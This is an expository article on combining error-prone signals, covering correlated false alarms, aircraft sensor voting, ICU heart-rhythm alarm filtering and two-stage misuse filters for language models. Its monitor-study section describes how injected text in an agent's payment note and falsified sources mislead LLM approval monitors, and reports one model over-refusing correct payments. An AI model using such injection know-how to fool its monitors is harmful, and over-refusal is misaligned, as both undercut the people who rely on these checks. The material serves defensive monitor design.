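The second signal has a false-alarm rate of 2% in every row, so testing it alone would give the same result in all five. In the last row, it correctly classifies 98% of harmless cases but cancels none of the primary classifier's false alarms. Precision is then slightly below the 0.94% that the primary classifier achieves alone, because the check still discards some true alarms.

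### Correlation overall and within each kind of case

The last column of the table gives the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no outcomes. It is 0 when the outcomes are independent and 1 when they always coincide. If the two false-alarm rates are f and g, then

combined false-alarm rate = f × g + phi × √(f × (1 − f) × g × (1 − g))

With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, the product is 0.0002 and the square root is 0.0139, about 70 times as large. A correlation of 0.014, which most researchers would call negligible, is therefore enough to double the surviving false alarms. When errors are rarer, an even smaller correlation makes the product formula inaccurate.

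This correlation has to come from harmless cases alone. Across all cases, two useful signals must be correlated, because both tend to flag dangerous cases and pass harmless ones. Write b for the base rate, and call the amount by which joint alarms exceed the product of the two alarm rates the covariance. Then

overall covariance = b × (covariance among dangerous cases) + (1 − b) × (covariance among harmless cases) + b × (1 − b) × (difference between the first signal's sensitivity and false-alarm rate) × (the same difference for the second)

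The last term is positive for any two signals that are better than chance, even if they share errors only by coincidence. It also depends on the proportion of dangerous cases. The two independent signals in the running example have an overall correlation of 0.83 in a test set where half the cases are dangerous, but 0.006 in the million cases. If half of the false alarms are shared, the correlation in the test set rises only from 0.83 to 0.84, while the surviving false alarms increase 25-fold. Overall correlation and overall rate of agreement are therefore almost useless for judging a cross-check.

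Among dangerous cases, correlation helps the confirmation rule. If the second signal's ten misses per 100 dangers include all five of the primary classifier's, the rule catches 90 dangers, compared with 85.5 if the misses are independent. If the misses never overlap, it catches 85. The number of dangers caught can therefore vary by only five, while the number of surviving false alarms among harmless cases can range from zero to 9,999. Correlation hurts the either-one rule, which relies on one signal catching what the other misses. If the misses fully overlap, its detections fall from 99.5 to 95, the number that the primary classifier catches alone.

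### Hard cases and common causes

Two signals can make the same errors even if they have no flaw in common, because some harmless cases look dangerous. Abbasi and colleagues' detector raised three times as many false alarms on such "hard negatives" as on ordinary sessions. Suppose that 1% of harmless cases are hard and that each signal flags half of them, while its overall false-alarm rate stays the same. Even if the signals err independently within the hard cases and within the ordinary ones, about 2,600 false alarms pass the check instead of 200, and nearly all of them are hard cases.

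A common cause is a single fault, input or blind spot that makes both signals err at once. Adding detectors doesn't help if the fault affects most of them. The three detectors in the earlier voting example produced 1,184 false alarms under two-out-of-three voting. A shared fault that set off two of them in one harmless case per thousand would raise the total to about 2,180.

The crash of XL Airways Germany flight 888T involved such a vote. On 27 November 2008 the Airbus A320 went down in the Mediterranean near Perpignan, France, during a check flight at the end of its lease, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on the fuselage that line up with the oncoming air. The flight computers used their readings to keep the nose from rising far enough to stall the wings, and discarded a reading that differed from the other two.

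Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly covering the sensors, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the final report by the BEA, the French accident investigators. Water entered at least two of the sensors and froze at about 32,000 feet. Albright, who reproduces the BEA's findings on a website for pilots, reports that sensors 1 and 2 stopped within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, both normal angles for cruising flight. Because they stopped almost together and at nearly the same angle, the monitoring system gave no warning. BEA's *Information Sheet I* states that neither moved again before the end of the flight.

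The crew then slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet to check that the stall protection worked. It never activated, because the two frozen sensors still indicated a safe angle. The third, working sensor set off the stall warning at 99 knots, since that warning didn't depend on the vote. The recordings ended 62 seconds later. The frozen sensors were only one of the causes. The crew had also improvised the check far below the prescribed altitude, and during the recovery nobody corrected the horizontal stabiliser, which the automatic trim had moved fully nose-up.

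A better second signal was available on board. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. The two results no longer matched, so a cockpit display showed a message to check the weight, but the crew didn't notice it.

The same fault later caused the opposite error. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* describes a flight on which two sensors stuck at about 4.5 degrees, above the limit of 4.2 for the aircraft's speed at that moment. The computer disregarded the correct third sensor because the other two gave similar values, so the protection activated without need and pushed the nose down. The crew landed safely. The US Department of Transportation has published a rule requiring this family of aircraft to have upgraded computers that better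 detect blocked sensors, including several at once.

### What the second signal shares with the first

Two signals that share less have fewer common causes of error. The table orders the usual choices of second signal from those that share the least with the classifier to those that share the most.

| Second signal | What it shares with the first | What can still mislead both |
|---|---|---|
| A different kind of physical sensor | The patient, machine or place it observes | An event that disturbs both, such as a patient moving |
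| Another record of the same event | The event, and sometimes the person or data feed behind both records | An error made before the records separate |
| A model's internal activations, checked against its text | The model and its input | An input unlike anything in the training examples of either check |
| Another model reading the same text | The whole input and much of the training data | False statements in the text, or a misconception common to both models |
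| The same model, prompted again | The input, the training and the model itself | Anything the model has learned wrongly |
| The same sensor a moment later | Everything but the moment | Any fault that lasts longer than the interval |

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. Anthropic's misuse filter combines a probe with a larger classifier.

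The order is only a rule of thumb, because it depends on which faults are likely. Taking a second reading a moment later often catches an intermittent fault from a loose wire, but it doesn't help with a frozen vane. Two sensors of the same type, mounted on the same fuselage and rinsed by the same workers, belong near the bottom of the table even though they are physically separate.

### Shared errors between language models

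Asking a second language model is the cheapest check when the evidence is text, but when two models both answer a question wrongly, they often choose the same wrong answer. Many designers assume that a model from another company will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time when both were wrong, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

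Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, by 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm, with accuracy held constant. A shared architecture added 8 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues note that concurrent work by Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion about more capable models. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of this effect, because when a key is wrong, two accurate models that both give the correct answer are counted as sharing an error.

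The 60% can't go into the formula for surviving false alarms. That formula depends on how often two models are wrong about the same case, and the 60% covers only cases where both are wrong. An alarm also has only one possible wrong verdict on each case, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The 60% does show that when models fail together, they tend to fail for a common reason rather than through unrelated mistakes.

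Models also erred together in a later study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right on more than 99% of questions. At least one of the models in the study was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote cannot identify which one.

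Prompting the same model again adds even less. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that when a weak model faces the same question many times, its wrong answers are often spread unevenly over the options, even though a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Because a model can keep returning to the same wrong answer, its agreement with itself is evidence of a stable error as much as of a correct verdict.

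### Twelve monitors on three sources

Two monitors can share a model, a source of information or both. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, measured which kind of sharing matters when someone tries to mislead the monitors. They checked payments that an AI agent proposed. Each monitor was one of four small language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B) reading one of three sources: the supplier's invoice e-mail, the company's own accounting record of the supplier, or the supplier's web portal. Any one source was enough to check the payment. All twelve monitors also read the agent's free-text justification for the payment.

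Such a monitor can miss a fraud by approving it, or raise a false alarm by blocking a correct payment. Zanolini tried to cause both errors by falsifying a source, or by adding misleading text to a source or to the agent's note. Zanolini ran a pilot study with 2,200 test items and a confirmation study with 6,560 new ones, and fixed the hypotheses and pass marks of each before querying any model.

On 99.9% of the 3,120 fraud items in the confirmation, the monitors that wrongly approved all read the same source. This partly follows from the design, because a falsified invoice can only mislead monitors that read invoices. But falsified invoices misled all four models alike, so replacing one model with another gave no protection. Attack text in the agent's note could have spread wrong approvals across the sources, because every monitor read the note, but it didn't. At best, it got its target to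 approve 8% of the frauds on which Zanolini developed the attack.

By contrast, misleading text in the agent's note caused as many as ten of the twelve monitors to block correct payments, whatever source they read. How often this happened depended on how readily each model obeyed instructions in its data. All 38 such texts made the Ministral monitors block at least half of the targeted payments, while 17 did so for Qwen, nine for Llama and none for Gemma. Which model a text was meant for made little difference. Nearly all of these errors disappeared when Zanolini hid the note from the monitors.

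For each of the 66 pairs of monitors, Zanolini calculated phi between their errors. Phi tended to be higher for pairs that shared a source (a rank correlation of 0.70), while sharing a model family made almost no difference (0.01). In this experiment, then, a different model reading the same document was a much weaker check than the same model reading a different document.

That suggests a rule that counts sources instead of votes and approves a payment if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different sources between them. In the confirmation, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments and the best vote count blocked 7.4%, with both approving 0.1% of frauds. That vote count weighted each monitor by the log-odds of its accuracy, which is similar to the optimal weighting for independent verdicts. A simple majority vote blocked 57%. Vote counts block more correct payments because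 one falsified source can produce four wrong approvals, so a safe unweighted vote needs at least five approvals. The worst misleading texts left only two to four monitors approving a correct payment, which is too few for that vote but usually enough to cover two sources. The size of the source rule's advantage is less certain than its direction, because the gap shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 percentage points when Zanolini chose the rules' settings without any of the texts written for one model family.

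Zanolini then gave a sample of the pilot's items to larger models, without fixing hypotheses in advance. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were wrong exactly when their own source contained falsified data, and none of the pilot's misleading text affected them. Gemini 4 Argon differed from them on one verdict in 1,020, when it blocked a correct payment. The three models came from three companies but made almost identical errors, so a second model reading the same source would have caught nothing that the first missed. With Opus and Astra as monitors, rules that required approval from two of the three sources made no errors on the held-out items. Requiring approval from all three blocked 31% of correct payments, because one falsified source was enough to cause a refusal.

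DeepSeek-V3.2 lacked this resistance despite being far larger than the original four models. It blocked 45% of correct payments when the agent's note contained misleading text, and no way of combining its three monitors brought that share below 34.5%. Opus had a different weakness, refusing 30% of correct payments when the evidence contained an apparent sign of tampering, whereas Astra, Argon and DeepSeek refused none. The two-source rule keeps that kind of caution from blocking correct payments as long as only one source looks suspicious.

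One of the tests that Zanolini had fixed in advance was whether any rule over the twelve small monitors could withstand every measured attack in both directions. The test failed. Such a rule is possible only if no two attacks, one causing approvals and the other causing refusals, together affect all twelve monitors. One text written against Gemma led ten monitors to block correct payments. The two that still approved, Qwen and Gemma, both read the invoice, and a falsified invoice could make the same two approve a fraud. A rule could not distinguish the correct payment from the fraud, because the same two monitors would approve in both cases. Zanolini therefore reports the worst-case result for this group as negative.

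Zanolini had also planned a test with a thirteenth monitor, and adding it fixed the problem. This monitor was a rule engine, an ordinary program that compares the payment's fields with the accounting record and reads no prose. Misleading text can't affect it, though a falsified record can. Under the attack that had defeated the first group, the approvers were now the two invoice readers and the rule engine, which together covered two sources. The required condition held for all the measured attacks, and the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote.

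Zanolini concedes that three rule engines would be enough if all three sources were structured records. Language models are needed to read e-mails or judge whether a request is plausible. The percentages come from invented payments and one set of instructions to the monitors, and Zanolini thinks those instructions probably helped keep the approval errors within one source. The three sources were also designed to be independent. In a real company, an invoice and a portal may draw on the same database, in which case they count as one source. An attacker who controls two independent sources also defeats the rule.

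### Measuring dependence

To measure dependence, a tester needs both signals' results on cases known to be harmless or dangerous. The joint false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that both signals flag. Dividing it by the primary classifier's false-alarm rate gives the share of that classifier's false alarms that the second signal also flags. If the two signals are independent, this share should match the rate at which the second signal flags the other harmless cases. The phi coefficient expresses the same comparison as a single number, calculated separately for harmless and dangerous cases. Pooling the cases would add the correlation that any two useful signals have because both flag dangerous cases more often than harmless ones.

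Dependence is hard to detect because joint errors are rare. At the rates of the running example, two signals that err independently would produce an average of two joint false alarms in 10,000 harmless cases, too few to distinguish independence from a dependence that doubles them. It takes far less work to collect false alarms from the primary classifier and run the second signal only on those, as a cascade does anyway. Thirty false alarms are enough to rule out the strongest dependence, since the second signal would pass an average of 0.6 of them if the errors were independent and 15 in the example where half the errors are shared. Detecting a rise in the pass rate from 2% to 4%, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 480 false alarms, and the classifier has to screen 48,000 harmless cases to produce them. Even if 1,000 false alarms are tested and 20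 pass, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 1.3% to 3.1%, which corresponds to a precision between 22% and 40%.

These numbers assume that the false alarms are separate events. In Drew and colleagues' hospital data, one patient accounted for 45% of the judged alarms, and a tester can learn little about the next patient from a thousand alarms produced by a few such patients. The tester should therefore treat the patient, user or attack as the unit when calculating uncertainty. Zanolini did this by resampling whole attack conditions instead of single verdicts.

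Dangerous cases are scarcer still. The million cases contain 95 true alarms, and if the second signal confirms 86 of them, its true confirmation rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. For the either-one rule, the tester needs the joint miss rate, which would be 0.5% if the two signals erred independently. Finding no joint misses among 100 dangerous cases only shows that the rate is probably below 3%.

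The labels used to test the cross-check must not share the signals' errors. When Kim and colleagues graded language models against another model's answers, models weaker than the grading model scored too high, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. A tester who uses a third language model to decide which alarms were true will likewise count some shared false alarms as real dangers and overestimate how well the cross-check works.

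Dependence measured in ordinary operation may also not predict dependence under attack. Zanolini's confirmation study compared how strongly two monitors' errors coincided on untouched payments with how strongly they coincided under attack, and the rank correlation was −0.11.

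## Checking heart-rhythm alarms against blood pressure

Hospital patients are often already connected to a sensor that measures a second, physically different signal, and nobody is trying to mislead the monitors. A bedside monitor checks the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, for dangerous heart rhythms. Most intensive-care patients also wear a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger to measure the oxygen in the blood. Some have an arterial line, a thin tube that connects an artery to a pressure sensor. Both devices record a wave with each pulse of blood, so a program can use either one to check an ECG alarm.

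### Why an electrocardiogram gives false alarms

Each heartbeat produces a sharp spike on the ECG, called the QRS complex, as the ventricles (the heart's main pumping chambers) contract. The monitor determines the rhythm from the timing and shape of these spikes. It raises false alarms when it counts spikes that don't come from the heart, misses real ones or misclassifies their shape.

Movement adds false spikes. Drew and colleagues show a recording from a monitor with seven leads, each of which measures the voltage between a different combination of electrodes. Six appear to show ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles. The seventh, which doesn't use the right-arm electrode, shows a normal heartbeat. The patient was probably right-handed and doing something like brushing their teeth. An electrode with dried-out gel or poor skin contact can have a similar effect.

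Weak spikes cause the opposite error, because a monitor that misses them registers a slowed or stopped heart. Under the American standard, monitors should ignore spikes smaller than 0.15 millivolts, so that they don't count the faint activity of the upper chambers as heartbeats when the ventricles have stopped. Some manufacturers set the limit higher, for instance at 0.5 millivolts. A pacemaker or a block in the heart's electrical pathways also widens the spikes, which makes ordinary beats look as if they started in the ventricles.

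A pulse wave can contradict these alarms because a heart that has stopped doesn't produce a regular pulse. The pressure sensor also sits away from the chest and picks up different interference. According to *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* (Clifford, Long and colleagues, 2008), noise above 20 cycles per second can disrupt heartbeat detection in the ECG without distorting the pressure reading. Noise below one cycle per second causes large errors in the pressure reading but affects only subtle features of the ECG. Large body movements can still disturb both sensors at once.

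### How the check works

In 2008, Aboukhalil, Nielsen and colleagues, in *Reducing False Alarm Rates for Critical Arrhythmias*, tested a program that checks each life-threatening ECG alarm against the arterial pressure wave. It uses fixed rules, with settings tuned on past alarms, and works as follows:

1. When an alarm starts, the program takes 17 seconds of the pressure wave, 13 from before the alarm and 4 from after it.
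2. It finds the start of each pulse and grades the pulse as normal or abnormal.
3. If too many pulses are abnormal, it keeps the alarm, because the pressure wave is too poor to contradict anything.
4. Otherwise it measures the gaps between pulses and compares them with the rhythm that the ECG indicated.
5. It suppresses the alarm if the two conflict, and keeps it if they don't.

The standard allows a monitor ten seconds to sound the alarm after most of these events begin. The monitors in the study took five or six seconds, which left room for the extra four seconds.

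The grading in the second step is a signal-quality check. Li, Mark and Clifford (2009), in *Artificial arterial blood pressure artifact models*, list the limits that one such check uses. A pulse is abnormal if, for example, its peak exceeds 300 millimetres of mercury, its peak and trough are less than 20 apart, or its peak differs from the previous pulse's by more than 20. They also describe six kinds of interference found in hospital recordings. Flushing the line probably drives the reading to its maximum, a pinched tube sends it to its minimum, and a clot flattens the wave. Without a quality check, a program could treat interference as a normal pulse and suppress a true alarm.

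Aboukhalil and colleagues left out the quality check for asystole (no heartbeat) and extreme bradycardia (fewer than 40 beats a minute), because the program searches for missing pulses and a stopped heart produces no pulses to grade. The program keeps an asystole alarm if the pressure wave contains a gap of more than three seconds. For extreme tachycardia (more than 140 beats a minute), it suppresses the alarm if even the shortest gap between pulses corresponds to a rate well below the monitor's limit.

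The team chose these settings by trying every combination on the alarms of 267 patients. From the combinations that suppressed the fewest true alarms, they picked the one that suppressed the most false ones. For asystole alarms, raising the permitted gap from one second to three suppressed more false alarms without suppressing any true ones. Beyond three seconds, the program began to suppress true alarms too, and their number rose quickly.

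### What the check removed and what it lost

The alarms came from MIMIC II, a public database of intensive-care recordings. Two reviewers judged each alarm independently, and a senior reviewer settled the 2,234 cases, out of 8,636, in which they disagreed or were unsure. After removing repeats, alarms without recordings and patients with a balloon pump assisting the heart, the team had 5,386 alarms from 447 patients. The table gives the results for all these alarms. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the likelihood ratio for the pressure wave agreeing with the alarm.

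| Alarm | Number | Share that were false | False alarms suppressed | True alarms suppressed | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | 579 | 90.7% | 93.5% | 0% | 15 |
| Extreme bradycardia | 717 | 29.3% | 81.0% | 0% | 5.3 |
| Extreme tachycardia | 1,877 | 23.1% | 63.7% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Ventricular fibrillation | 313 | 79.6% | 58.2% | 0% | 2.4 |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 1,900 | 46.6% | 33.0% | 9.4% | 1.4 |
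| All | 5,386 | 42.7% | 59.7% | 3.1% | 2.4 |

Precision rose from 57% to 76%. Aboukhalil and colleagues report that false alarms fell from 42.7% to 17.2%, but the 17.2% is a share of all the original alarms, including the suppressed ones. About 24% of the remaining alarms would be false. The researchers also report a 2.4% overall loss of true alarms, but their counts give the 3.1% in the table.

The method suppressed none of the 19 true asystole alarms in the 180 patients held back for testing, but with so few alarms, the real loss rate could be as high as about 15%. An earlier trial by some of the same researchers, on 89 alarms from 21 patients, had suppressed every false alarm and no true ones. They correctly expected that this result would not hold on more data. The reviewers also saw the pressure wave when they labelled the alarms, so if it misled both them and the program, a suppressed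 true alarm would be counted as a correctly suppressed false one.

The check also can't catch events the monitor missed. Aboukhalil and colleagues estimate that the recordings contain another 200 to 300 dangerous events that set off no alarm.

### Why ventricular tachycardia defeats the check

The pressure wave shows whether the heart is pumping, which is enough to refute an asystole alarm, but it doesn't show where each beat starts. Ventricular tachycardia differs from an ordinary fast heartbeat mainly in where its beats start, and at moderate rates the heart can still pump well. Clifford explains in *False alarm reduction in critical care* that the slower the rhythm, the more normal the other signals look. The ventricular tachycardia alarm also needs only five ventricular beats in a row at 100 a minute, which take about three seconds and may barely change the pressure.

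The program suppressed a ventricular tachycardia alarm only if every pulse looked normal and even the shortest gap between pulses implied a rate below 80 beats per minute. It still suppressed about 95 true alarms along with 292 false ones. For the other four alarm types, it suppressed 1,082 false alarms and no true ones. Aboukhalil and colleagues therefore suggest leaving ventricular tachycardia out, which would keep every true alarm in their data and still suppress 47% of the false ones.

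Some of the lost alarms may not have mattered much. Most episodes in Drew and colleagues' hospital were too short to need treatment, and an episode that leaves the pulse normal is less urgent than one that stops it. Drew and colleagues propose alarms that pick out the episodes most likely to cause symptoms, such as those above 140 beats a minute that lower the arterial pressure. The pressure wave would then help rank true alarms by urgency, which it is better suited to than deciding whether the rhythm is ventricular.

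### The 2015 challenge

PhysioNet, which publishes medical recordings for research, and the conference Computing in Cardiology made the problem into an open competition. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*, describe its data: 1,250 alarms of the same five types, from four hospitals in the United States and Europe and three makers of monitors. Each recording had two ECG leads and at least one pulse wave. The organisers published 750 of the recordings for training and kept 500, from different patients, for a hidden test. In the real-time event, programs received only the five minutes before the alarm. In the retrospective event, they also received the 30 seconds after it. The organisers scored each program as follows:

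score = 100 × (true alarms kept + false alarms suppressed) / (true alarms kept + false alarms suppressed + false alarms kept + 5 × true alarms suppressed)

The hidden test had 157 true alarms and 343 false ones, so a program that kept every alarm would score 31.4 and one that suppressed every alarm would score 30.4. The factor of five for suppressed true alarms applies only to the denominator, so at a score of about 81, suppressing one more true alarm lowers the score as much as keeping 4.3 more false ones.

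Thirty-eight teams submitted 215 entries. Plešinger and colleagues won the real-time event with a score of 81.39, keeping 92% of true alarms and suppressing 88% of false ones. Their program removed about 24 false alarms for each true one it lost. If losing a true alarm is more than 24 times as bad as letting a false one sound, the hospital would do better with no filter. Since all five alarms warn of possible death, a factor of five for lost true alarms seems low, and it favours programs with losses that Aboukhalil and colleagues had ruled out.

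Waiting 30 seconds after an alarm to collect more data improved the results. Fallet and colleagues won the retrospective event, which allowed this wait, with a score of 85.04. They suppressed 80% of false alarms and only 1% of true ones, which was probably a single alarm. But a 30-second wait breaks the standard that alarms must sound within ten seconds, and Clifford and colleagues suggest reconsidering that standard.

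A majority vote of all 38 final entries scored only 60.15 in the real-time event, because many of them were weak. A vote of the best 13 scored 84.26, higher than any single entry, although the organisers chose 13 by looking at the test results.

A simple pulse check did badly. One of the organisers' example programs, which suppressed an alarm if a good-quality pulse wave contradicted it, removed 38% of the false alarms but also 14% of the true ones, and scored 45.07. On the challenge's web page, *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*, Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015) call a simple check of this kind "particularly unsuitable" for the two ventricular alarms, which made up just over half of the test. The better entries gained much of their advantage by analysing the ECG more carefully. In the journal issue that followed, Kalidas and Tamil had the highest score for ventricular tachycardia,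 76.7, with a program that ignored the pulse for that alarm.

### Learned models that use several signals

Several teams replaced hand-written rules with models that learn from labelled alarms how to weigh the signals. Au-Yeung, Sahani and colleagues (2019), in *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*, trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on measurements of the ECG, pulse and pressure and on the quality of each signal. Their real-time score on the hidden test was 79.89, slightly below the 2015 winner's. After seeing that they had scored poorly on bradycardia alarms, they rewrote the rule for those alarms and reached 83.08, the highest published score at the time. The first score is the fairer estimate for new patients, because they made the change after seeing the test results. For both ventricular alarms, the measurements that mattered most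 came from the ECG.

Au-Yeung and colleagues also cite an earlier learned model by Li and colleagues that suppressed no true alarms. It suppressed 86.4% of false asystole alarms but only 19.7% of false ventricular tachycardia alarms.

Neural networks can learn from the raw waves instead of chosen measurements. *Single-modal and multi-modal false arrhythmia alarm reduction* (Mousavi, Fotoohinasab and Afghah, 2020) describes a network trained on the ECG, pulse and pressure together. It kept 93.9% of true alarms and suppressed 92.1% of false ones. These results come from the challenge's public recordings, not the hidden test, and only 220 of the 750 had all three signals. With a single ECG lead, the network kept 90.7% of true ventricular tachycardia alarms and suppressed 88.3% of false ones.

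The second signal can also measure the interference instead of the heart. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* (2026) adds an accelerometer, which records movement, to an ECG that patients wear in daily life. The learned model's false-alarm rate fell from 14.0% to 4.7%. At 100,000 heartbeats a day, the lower rate would still produce about 4,700 false alarms, though requiring five abnormal beats in a row should reduce that to fewer than 500.

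Aboukhalil, Au-Yeung, Mousavi and their colleagues, as well as the challenge teams, all used stored recordings, so their results don't show how using a filter would affect nurses or patients. In 2008, Aboukhalil and colleagues called for a small controlled trial. Eleven years later, Au-Yeung and colleagues still listed obstacles to bedside use, mainly that their program would miss some true alarms.

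*Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* (Edgar, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a bedside test. The researchers recruited intensive-care patients whose doctors had decided to end life support, and recorded the patients' pulses with a wristband until death. In the final test group, their program detected all 23 cardiac arrests, with one false alert in 172.5 hours of recordings. But it used fixed rules instead of a learned model, ran only after the recordings were complete, and did not check ECG alarms.

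Checking ECG alarms can't catch an arrest that triggers no alarm. In 21 of the 43 arrests across all the study's groups, the heart still had electrical activity but produced no pulse. An ECG monitor may raise no alarm in such a case, and a pulse check that runs only after an alarm would then miss the arrest. The wristband's program monitors the pulse continuously and raises an alert when the wave shrinks by two-thirds and no longer looks like a pulse for ten seconds. It therefore treats a poor signal as evidence of danger, whereas in the pressure check a poor signal only prevents the program from suppressing an alarm.

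### How much the electrocardiogram can do alone

Drew and colleagues' data suggest that many of these false alarms could have been caught without a second signal. Their nurse researchers had an arterial pressure wave for only 28% of the alarms they judged. In MIMIC II, 63.8% of patients had an arterial line at some point in their stay, but those without one are probably more active and so have more false alarms. The pulse oximeter is more practical, since its wave was available for 96% of the judged alarms.

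But the nurses seldom needed either, because they could judge 94% of the alarms from the seven ECG leads alone. At least one lead showed visible heartbeats in 91% of the false asystole alarms and 94% of the false alarms for a three-second pause. Only 9% of the false alarms had a poor ECG signal, so noise was not the main problem. The patient who accounted for almost half of the judged alarms had weak spikes in the six leads that use only the limb electrodes, but strong ones in the chest lead. A monitor that used every lead to find heartbeats could have avoided those alarms.

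The pressure check may have succeeded partly because the first signal, the ECG, was poor. The hospital that supplied Aboukhalil and colleagues' data had set its monitors to analyse one ECG lead, although they could analyse several. The researchers acknowledge that this may have raised the number of false alarms. Most of the false asystole alarms came from weak spikes in the ECG.

The maker of the monitors in Drew and colleagues' study tested a better ECG program on the same recordings. In *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements*, Kaski, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2015) found that it gave 66% fewer false alarms than the old program, and they detected no loss of true events. That is more than the 59.7% that the pressure check suppressed, but two choices made the new program's result look better. They left out 24 patients, who had produced 81.3% of the false alarms,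 because they blamed those alarms on monitor settings or the patients' conditions. They also assumed that nurses had left the old program at its normal sensitivity to weak spikes. With the high setting for ten patients with weak spikes, the reduction in false alarms fell to 18%.

A program may not be able to match the nurses, who were formally trained to read ECGs and could scroll through the recording for as long as they liked. In 9% of the false asystole alarms, no lead showed a visible heartbeat, so only another kind of evidence could show they were false. Drew and colleagues suggest using the pulse before any alarm sounds. The monitor would count spikes as small as 0.15 millivolts as heartbeats, especially if their rate matches the pulse rate from the pulse oximeter or the arterial line.

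## Two-stage filters for misuse of language models

Unlike a heart monitor, which can check one sensor against another, a filter on a language model can use only the text of a conversation and the numbers that the model computes while processing it. AI companies check one against the other to keep people from getting help with, for example, biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. Almost all of their traffic is harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate would annoy many customers, and running a second large model on every conversation would be expensive. A cascade reduces both problems by running the second check only on conversations that the first one flags.

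People try to get past these filters, a problem that heart monitors don't have. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model give help that its safeguards should prevent. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the forbidden questions in a field.

### Activation probes and external classifiers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of activations, from which the probe, a small classifier, learns to recognise harmful content. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

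logit = weight 1 × activation 1 + weight 2 × activation 2 + … + constant

The logit is the natural logarithm of the estimated odds that the content is harmful. A logit of 0 means even odds, and a logit of −4.6 means odds of about 1 to 100.

An external classifier is a separate language model that reads the text and outputs a score. It doesn't depend on the main model's activations, but it has to process every token from scratch. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the computation needed by a probe and an external classifier, using two of Google's open models. A probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as an external classifier needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. The probe needs less computation because it reuses activations the main model has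 already computed to write its answer.

### How Constitutional Classifiers++ works

Cunningham and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their system is named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what Claude may and may not help with. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives college chemistry homework as an example of permitted help and making chemical weapons as an example of forbidden help. Language models turn the rules into training examples.

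The version for Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as follows:

1. While Claude processes the prompt and writes its answer, a linear probe computes a score from the activations at each token.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, nothing further happens. This is the case for about 94.5% of traffic.
3. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system escalates the exchange to an external classifier, which Anthropic made by further training a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It evaluates the answer together with the prompt.
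4. The system combines the two logits: final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × external classifier.
5. If the final score exceeds a second threshold, the system refuses the request or stops the answer.

Anthropic ran this version on live traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores conversations without acting on them. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500. The second stage therefore cancels about 99% of the probe's alarms.

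The system adds the two scores, so a very confident probe can outweigh an external classifier that disagrees. Suppose the second threshold is 0 and the classifier gives an exchange a logit of −3, meaning "probably harmless". If the probe's logit is 1, the final score is −0.8 and the system suppresses the alarm. If the probe's logit is 4, the final score is 0.85 and the system keeps the alarm. A strict confirmation rule would cancel both alarms.

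Summing the scores can't help with an attack that keeps the probe's score low, because a cascade can't catch what its first stage misses. The designers therefore want a low first threshold. In an earlier cascade, they set it so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of known attacks.

### Averaging over neighbouring tokens

A probe produces a score at every token, so a long answer gives it thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. One word with unusual activations could block an entire harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the logits of 16 consecutive tokens during training. If one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 around it have logits of −4, the average is −3.25, and the spike has no effect. If all 16 have a logit of 2, the average is also 2 and the probe still raises its alarm. In operation, the system uses a running average that gives the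 most recent tokens the most weight, because it needs to store only one number:

new average = a × current logit + (1 − a) × previous average

Here a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Averaging, like taking a second reading from the same sensor, doesn't remove persistent errors, such as a high score throughout a long, harmless discussion of toxicology.

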